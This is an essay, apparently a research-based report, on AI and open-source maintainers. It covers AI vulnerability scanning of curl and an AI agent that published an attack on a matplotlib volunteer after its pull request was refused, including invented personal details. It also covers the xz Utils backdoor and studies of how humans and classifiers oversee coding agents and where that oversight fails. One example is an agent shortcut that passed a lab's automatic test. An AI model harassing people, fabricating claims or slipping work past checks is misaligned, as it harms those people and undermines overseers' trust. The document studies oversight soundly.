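After Anthropic found the high-severity flaw, curl joined the company's OSS Scanner programme, which uses AI to search important open-source software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities, about three months' worth of reports at curl's September 2025 rate. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the curl team set aside.

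Stenberg filed the 45 findings on GitHub over several days to soften the effect on his colleagues. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the assessment results.

| Maintainers' assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding was backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 findings identified something that needed fixing, which is a high rate of accuracy, though lower than the email claimed. On 18 November the team had still not dealt with eleven of the bugs.

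The confirmed share was lower than the 2026 average, but the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, partly to protect themselves from trivial claims. Under the older standard, they might have confirmed more of the scanner's findings.

Most of the bugs were also theoretical, in that no user had run into them. Some findings came with a usable fix, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg was glad to learn of the flaws but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so minor. He also thought somebody else would probably have found and reported them anyway, so leaving the programme might not save much work.

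Another 25 low-severity findings arrived in the first week of December. The team had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with a release the following Wednesday, and it postponed the new batch until afterwards. It had taken similar short breaks before its September and October releases. These breaks are less drastic than a month-long closure, and they let the maintainers, rather than the senders, decide when reports get read.

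### An AI agent's attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Curl's maintainers struggled with the number of reports they had to judge. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, faced an attack on his reputation over a single refusal. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month.

An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request that would make the code slightly faster. Willison (2026) noted that the agent was responding to an issue the project had labelled a good first task. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. Shambaugh closed the request, a step he considered routine.

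The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, looked up his personal information and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects, according to Shambaugh's account, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

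Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026) quotes the operator, who described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The agent switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

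The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the changes and blog about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post attacking Shambaugh or reading it before publication. When the agent reported criticism of the post, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator later apologised to Shambaugh but did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days.

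The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." It also contained instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and none to make personal attacks. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own instructions.

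Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. In an earlier post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), he showed that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. The speed and style of the writing also suggested that an AI wrote it.

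This is good evidence that software was running the account. It is weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have ordered it in one short message. Nobody can check the operator's denial without the agent's full logs, and the published personality file could be incomplete or invented. The most likely explanation is that the agent attacked on its own, but this is unproven.

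The agent in effect had two overseers. The operator could have stopped it at any time but gave it little attention and had told it not to ask. Shambaugh was attentive but could only refuse the code, not stop the agent. Refusing was quick because matplotlib's policy meant he did not have to debate the merits of the change, but he spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public reply. He called the attack ineffectual but thought it could work on someone with more to hide. The agent's GitHub account became inactive after he asked the operator to shut it down.

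People have worn down maintainers without AI. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a widely used data compression package, largely alone. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to let someone else take over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, hid a back door in two releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Jia Tan's identity remains unknown, and many researchers suspect but cannot prove that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation. The takeover took more than two years of patient work on one project, but an AI agent could keep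 up that kind of pressure on many projects at once.

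## An experiment on approving an AI coding agent's commands

The operator behind MJ Rathbun told the agent not to ask before acting, but many coding agents do. Their users may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. Long before such agents existed, psychologists had studied two parts of this job: keeping watch for a long time and looking for something that is rarely there.

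### Long watches and rare targets

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He recreated their work in a laboratory and published the first results in 1948. An observer watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps around a blank white background and had to report an occasional double step. Accuracy fell steeply in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

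Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or even remove the decline. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about what explains the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). People may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, want more evidence before reporting a signal, or stop looking. The last is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data.

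People are more likely to miss a target simply because it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test in 2007 for *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asking 20 young adults to look for a tool among as many as 18 pictured objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

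| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Tools missed when people could correct themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

The standard measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of targets they find, *F* is their false alarm rate, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For people who could not correct themselves, *d*′ comes to about 3.7 in all three rows. They could recognise a tool as well as before, but had become readier to answer that there was none. They also answered faster just before a miss than just before a success. Those with a correction key often realised their mistake at once and reversed it. A user who approves a command rarely gets that chance, because the agent runs it straight away.

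Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity caused many misses in radiology, where people spend much longer on each image. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms.

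### One dangerous prompt per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people answered these requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

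Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether each action may go ahead.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
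|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They blocked 15 per cent of the commands it blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

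A classifier that blocked nearly everything would also score well on this test, and Anthropic did not report how often either side blocked harmless commands in the study. But Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share of harmless actions blocked at 0.4 per cent, in a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' work, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands the study used. If the testers saw only a few, the 89 per cent is much less certain than one would expect from a sample of 1,053.

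### How much was fatigue?

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like the one Mackworth found, which also set in quickly.

But 17 per cent is already very low. If the testers had kept up that rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, a gain of 36. The classifier blocked 794 more than they actually did. Fatigue within the session therefore explains only about a twentieth of the gap.

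Even that estimate is shaky. A tester who approves everything without reading gets through prompts quickly, so the sessions that reached 50 prompts may have included more such people. On the other hand, some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners who use AI agents by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 34 per cent of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. A habit built up over months would lower the score from the first prompt, so the experiment would not measure it as fatigue.

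Rarity cannot explain the whole gap either, because Wolfe's searchers still found 70 per cent of the targets when only one image in a hundred contained one. Searching was their entire task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to write software, and each prompt interrupted them.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, though its earlier article gave 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

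The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, a much higher rate than for single commands. This suggests they still read at least some of what the agent shows them. A plan describes the work as a whole, and users know what they want from that, but judging a single command may require them to work out the side effects of a line of code.

The two rates also measure different things. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and sending it back before work begins takes little effort. Nobody has shown that users would catch more dangerous commands if they reviewed them as part of a plan.

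Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on the form of the question in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient was acceptable and the file name looked ordinary, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing where the file came from. Four groups of 20 each saw a different version of the prompt.

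| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

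Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Spelling it out did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 under both fuller versions.

Prompts that don't show what a command will do have also contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

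More informative prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 17 seconds longer with the last version than with the short description, or nearly half an hour over 100 prompts. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, each careful reading costs an extra 28 cents. If careful reading lowers the chance of approving a dangerous command by 31 percentage points, as in the experiment, it is worth the cost only when the expected damage per prompt exceeds about 91 cents. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, each dangerous command would have to cause more than $900 of damage on average. The threshold is higher if careful reading helps less when danger is rare. Like Downs's voters, a developer can sensibly choose not to look closely when little is at stake.

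### Whether higher stakes make people careful

Anthropic's testers had little to lose, since the code was not theirs and the project was not real. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of people said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and about three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. If these answers reflect what people do, the 13.6 per cent understates the share of dangerous commands developers would block on their own projects. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

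Low stakes alone do not produce such a low rate. The volunteers in the invoice experiment had nothing to lose either, and they still refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) simulated a day in which people without a software background supervised an agent that handled their email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, even though no real money was involved.

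These studies differ from Anthropic's in several ways. Unwanted requests were common, the people judging them had no other work to finish, and Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language. An unwanted lounge pass is also a different kind of mistake from a destructive command. The comparison cannot show which difference matters most, but it means low stakes are an incomplete explanation.

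High stakes do not reliably produce careful approval either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did, but the difference is too small to be reliable. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more approval without close review than the rest for six of seven kinds of action.

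Developers who knew about the dangers did not report being more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. These are self-reports, and they do not show that awareness makes anyone careless. The result is similar to Mackworth's finding that his observers did no better when he urged them to concentrate.

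Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close scrutiny. That may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, although careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize risky actions.

The most plausible explanation for the 13.6 per cent is that the prompts interrupted people's work with a technical question whose answer was almost always yes. Fatigue then made a poor result worse. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to plant dangerous requests in people's own projects, without letting them run, and randomly vary the wording and frequency of the prompts.

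### What the flagged sessions can show

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from customers who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

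These are shares of flagged sessions only, so they do not measure how often each mode leads to harm. Suppose people run the same number of sessions in each mode, and 24 sessions in each do serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 auto mode sessions but only 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4 and 6.3 per cent even though the two modes are equally safe.

Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode to check each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when the reviewers are good. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the controlled study.

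### Making automated review the default

By the time Anthropic changed its default, many users had stopped relying on permission prompts. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code. Without automated review, the commands the agent ran for these users would realistically have received hardly any review.

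On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Large business customers could opt in, and users could switch back. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. For all other actions, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. In tests that Anthropic described, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent.

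The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. By contrast, industry supplied much of the information the EPA relied on for the air-toxics rules.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. This limit stops an agent from trying indefinitely, the way a patent applicant can. But it also hands the decision to a person, and people did far worse than the classifier in Anthropic's study.

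There is some reason to expect people to do better with the prompts that remain. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. A person who reviews them all faces one dangerous action in every 200. If the classifier blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones, about half of what it blocks is dangerous. Wolfe's searchers missed far fewer targets when half the images contained one. (How often an agent should refer actions to a person is a separate question.)

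In Yan's experiment, participants did not block a larger share of unrequested actions when a model screened the agent's actions first. The model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. This raised the share of unrequested actions among the prompts from 39 to 70 per cent, but participants blocked 54 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the 60 per cent blocked by people who saw every action. Unrequested actions were common in both versions, so the experiment did not test what happens when filtering makes a very rare danger common.

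Letting users set rules in advance did no better. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only 40 per cent of unrequested actions. They still reported feeling in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably from the other groups' ratings.

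Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, and Vorwerck, writing for the company, says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Saving users time on prompts may therefore leave colleagues or volunteers with more code to review, as happened with curl. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but asks for more outside confirmation of the company's broader security claims.

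The classifier misses some harmful actions, including 17 per cent in a small sample of real cases, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its earlier article called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. The 13.6 per cent figure does not directly contradict this advice, because it measures how people handle routine prompts on a project that isn't theirs. An engineer who reviews a few important changes to a familiar system has more time for each one and more reason to be careful. But the survey answers from developers of safety-critical systems suggest that such care can't be assumed, and neither the tester study nor the flagged sessions measured how much harm careful review prevents.

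## How often an agent should stop and ask, and what European law requires

An agent's escalation rate is the share of its actions that it sends to a person for approval. An agent that asks permission for every action gives its overseer the most chances to catch a mistake, but also the most requests to read. A lower rate could make oversight safer if the person reads the remaining requests more carefully, but the agent's other actions go ahead without review.

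### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off for a coding agent. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold sends a larger share of actions to a person.

The simulated person reviews the first *C* actions perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches a floor of 20 per cent. At review number *l*, the chance is

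*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th on. Turan tried three values of *C* and looked for the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Capacity *C* | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
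|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of actions. The reviewer's capacity mattered more than the escalation rate. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who was asked about every action let through 39 per cent of the dangerous ones, slightly fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let through at the best escalation rate.

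Turan assumed the reviewer's decline rather than measuring it in people. The finding that too many requests can backfire follows directly from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges, so the simulation is not evidence that real reviewers behave this way.

The 64 per cent is not a sensible setting for a real project either, because Turan tested the guard on 125 actions chosen to be difficult and counted 83 of them as dangerous, whereas most of what a coding agent does is harmless. The labels were also one person's judgement, and others might disagree. When Turan had a language model label the same actions, it called 45 of them safe as a "cautious" reviewer and 87 safe as a "pragmatic" one.

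### A hundred actions, ten of them dangerous

Now suppose dangerous actions are rarer. An agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25.

| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 4.4 |
| The 40 that the guard ranks riskiest, including 9 dangerous ones | 1.5 |
| The 40 that the guard ranks riskiest, including 5 dangerous ones | 5.3 |
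| 40 actions chosen at random, including 4 dangerous ones | 6.2 |
| All 100 actions, split between two fresh reviewers | 1.3 |

In the second row, the guard lets one dangerous action through, and the reviewer, who is only slightly tired by the fortieth request, misses on average about 0.5 of the other nine. If the guard ranks actions poorly, its mistakes outweigh the benefit of a fresher reviewer. Reviewing only the top 40 is better than reviewing everything only if those 40 include at least six of the ten dangerous actions. Turan's guard ranked actions poorly on the difficult test set, where it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too.

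The order of the reviews also matters. If the reviewer saw all 100 actions with the riskiest 40 first, and those 40 included nine dangerous ones, about 1.2 dangerous actions would get through. That is better than stopping after 40, because even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. In this model, extra requests do harm only when they come before a dangerous one. An agent that needs an answer before it can continue cannot sort its requests by risk, but it could save the routine ones and present them together at the end.

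The model also makes the optimistic assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect. Suppose the reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5 per cent afterwards, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. A reviewer who checked everything would then miss 8.9 of the ten dangerous actions, and one who checked only the riskiest 40 actions would miss 8.5. Choosing the right escalation rate therefore helps a good reviewer far more than a poor one.

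Yan found that screening did not help people catch a larger share of unrequested actions. This is not evidence for or against Turan's formula, because participants answered at most 18 prompts and the formula, with a capacity of 25, predicts no fatigue by then. A proper test would need sessions of at least 100 prompts, with escalation rates assigned at random.

### Where to put the checks in a long task

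Some agents do not ask until they have finished. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking a trip, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. When the result was wrong, they usually read the agent's history from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

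The researchers built a model of this routine that chooses when to ask the user to check. Each step has a known chance of success, and one error spoils everything after it. Even an agent that gets 93 per cent of steps right will complete 16 steps without an error only 31 per cent of the time. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

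*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [find + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* between *i* and *j* where the first error could occur, and *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *k*. Working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, gives the schedule with the shortest expected time.

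In the study's online shopping task, the agent took eight steps of 20 seconds each. If it makes a mistake in step 1 and the user discovers it at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 8, the earlier check just adds time.

Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They shortened the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the extra checks,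 and seven preferred a single check at the end.

The time saving is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. The success rates used in the model imply that about a third of tasks would have no errors, and checks in those tasks only take time. The study also compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so it shows that some checks along the way help, but not that the model places them better than a simple rule such as "ask every four steps". The researchers compared other schedules only in simulations.

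The model also assumes that users notice every error when they check, but in the earlier observations, people failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. It also counts only time, although an agent can send money to the wrong person in a second. As agents become more accurate, the model will schedule fewer checks, even if a rare remaining mistake would be disastrous. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the calculation and always requiring a check before a high-stakes action.

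Turan's model includes the reviewer's fatigue but not the time that reviewing takes, while this model includes the user's time but not fatigue. A realistic schedule would have to account for both, which would require measuring how people's accuracy changes over a working day.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain systems used in hiring and policing, and some AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent usually wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants probably would.

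The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

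Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. But awareness may not help much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify what the system proposed.

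The article does not cap how many decisions a person may review, require breaks, or set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An employer could give one person 500 decisions a day and still provide every ability on the list, though a court might hold that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that pace. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary support, which might include enough time. But neither article gives a figure, so an overseer who complains of having too much to review has no clear legal standard to cite.

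Inspectors will also find it hard to verify that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests do not suit it. An inspector can check in a minute that a stop button works, but needs an experiment to find out whether a tired employee would press it at the right moment. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, suggests that regulators should require people to demonstrate that they can override a system when necessary, instead of just requiring a reviewer to be present.

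Article 14 has one firm staffing rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Two checks help most if the checkers make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 30 per cent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 9 per cent. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both checkers. Working in pairs did not help Wolfe's searchers find more of the rare targets.

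None of these duties applies yet. High-risk systems on the Act's main list, which includes hiring and policing, were due to come under Article 14 on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For AI inside regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The text of the amending law, published by the Council of the EU, refers to delays in preparing the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply. Those standards could still include figures for workload.

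### Rest, rotation and separate roles

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation deprives operators of practice but still requires them to take over when something unusual happens. They propose many remedies, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them. The table lists several of these alongside the available tests on people.

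| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Fatigue | A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's watch-keeping task |
| Rotation between tasks, and shifts | Fatigue and loss of skill | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
| Separating the reviewer from those who benefit | A motive to approve | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
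| Planted errors | Inattention | Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved image searches but caused more false alarms |
| Prompts that restore context | Not knowing what the agent has done | Unsafe approvals fell from 55 to 24 per cent in the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues |
| Checks during a long task | Finding errors too late | Zhou and colleagues found a 13.5 per cent time saving but did not measure harm |

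The evidence for breaks and planted errors comes from studies of people watching a dial or searching pictures, not supervising agents. Only the studies in the last two rows involve decisions about an agent's work, and both used simulated tasks.

Rotation and shifts help only with fatigue, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start of the session. That conflicts with Turan's formula, under which four reviewers who each took 25 of the 100 actions would miss nothing. Each new reviewer also has to find out what the agent has been doing, so frequent handovers could cause mistakes. Rotation is also impossible for someone who runs a coding agent alone.

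A person who approves an agent's actions often wants the task finished, just as patent examiners earn credit for disposing of applications. Mitchell and colleagues would separate the roles by giving the decision to someone who does not benefit from approval, and would drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. But an outsider usually knows less about the task, so a separate reviewer would also need good records.

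An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the overseer catches them. If the overseer misses several in a row, the organisation could require a break or retraining. This remedy would show better than the others whether oversight is working, because it measures the catch rate directly. But it is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers might use the results to judge staff. Overseers might also learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

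The paper also describes how poor oversight could make agents worse. Developers often train models on signs of user approval. If tired people approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing more of it, even if nobody intends this. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

### Errors that look like success

Asking at the right time is of little use if the person cannot see what is wrong. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe several such cases from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. (Samir Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works are not independent.)

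One task asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. A reviewer who checked only the final figure would have approved it, and in Zhou and colleagues' model that approval would also have marked every earlier step as correct.

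Another kind of error came from moving data between Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. If an agent overlooks this difference, every label on a video of a walking fly can shift by one frame. The program runs without an error message, and the graph still looks reasonable.

More information does not necessarily help. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The record was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute.

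The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so two lines showing the positions of its front legs should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, something has already gone wrong. He can see at a glance whether the plotted movement still looks like walking, but he would not see a single-frame error. Passi and Singh want agents to display cues like this instead of complete logs. Such cues are hard to build into a general-purpose agent because someone who knows the subject has to choose them.

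They also recommend that organisations give overseers dedicated time, training and staff, and specify who may halt an agent or require it to redo its work. These recommendations would fill some of the gaps in Article 14, but they are based on close observation of one laboratory and have not been tested in a trial.

Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and one in which showing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors. The fuller prompts in the invoice experiment had the opposite effect, possibly because they stated what the action would do, which people could compare with their own instructions, whereas an account of a model's reasoning can be persuasive even when the conclusion is wrong.

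### Green's objection

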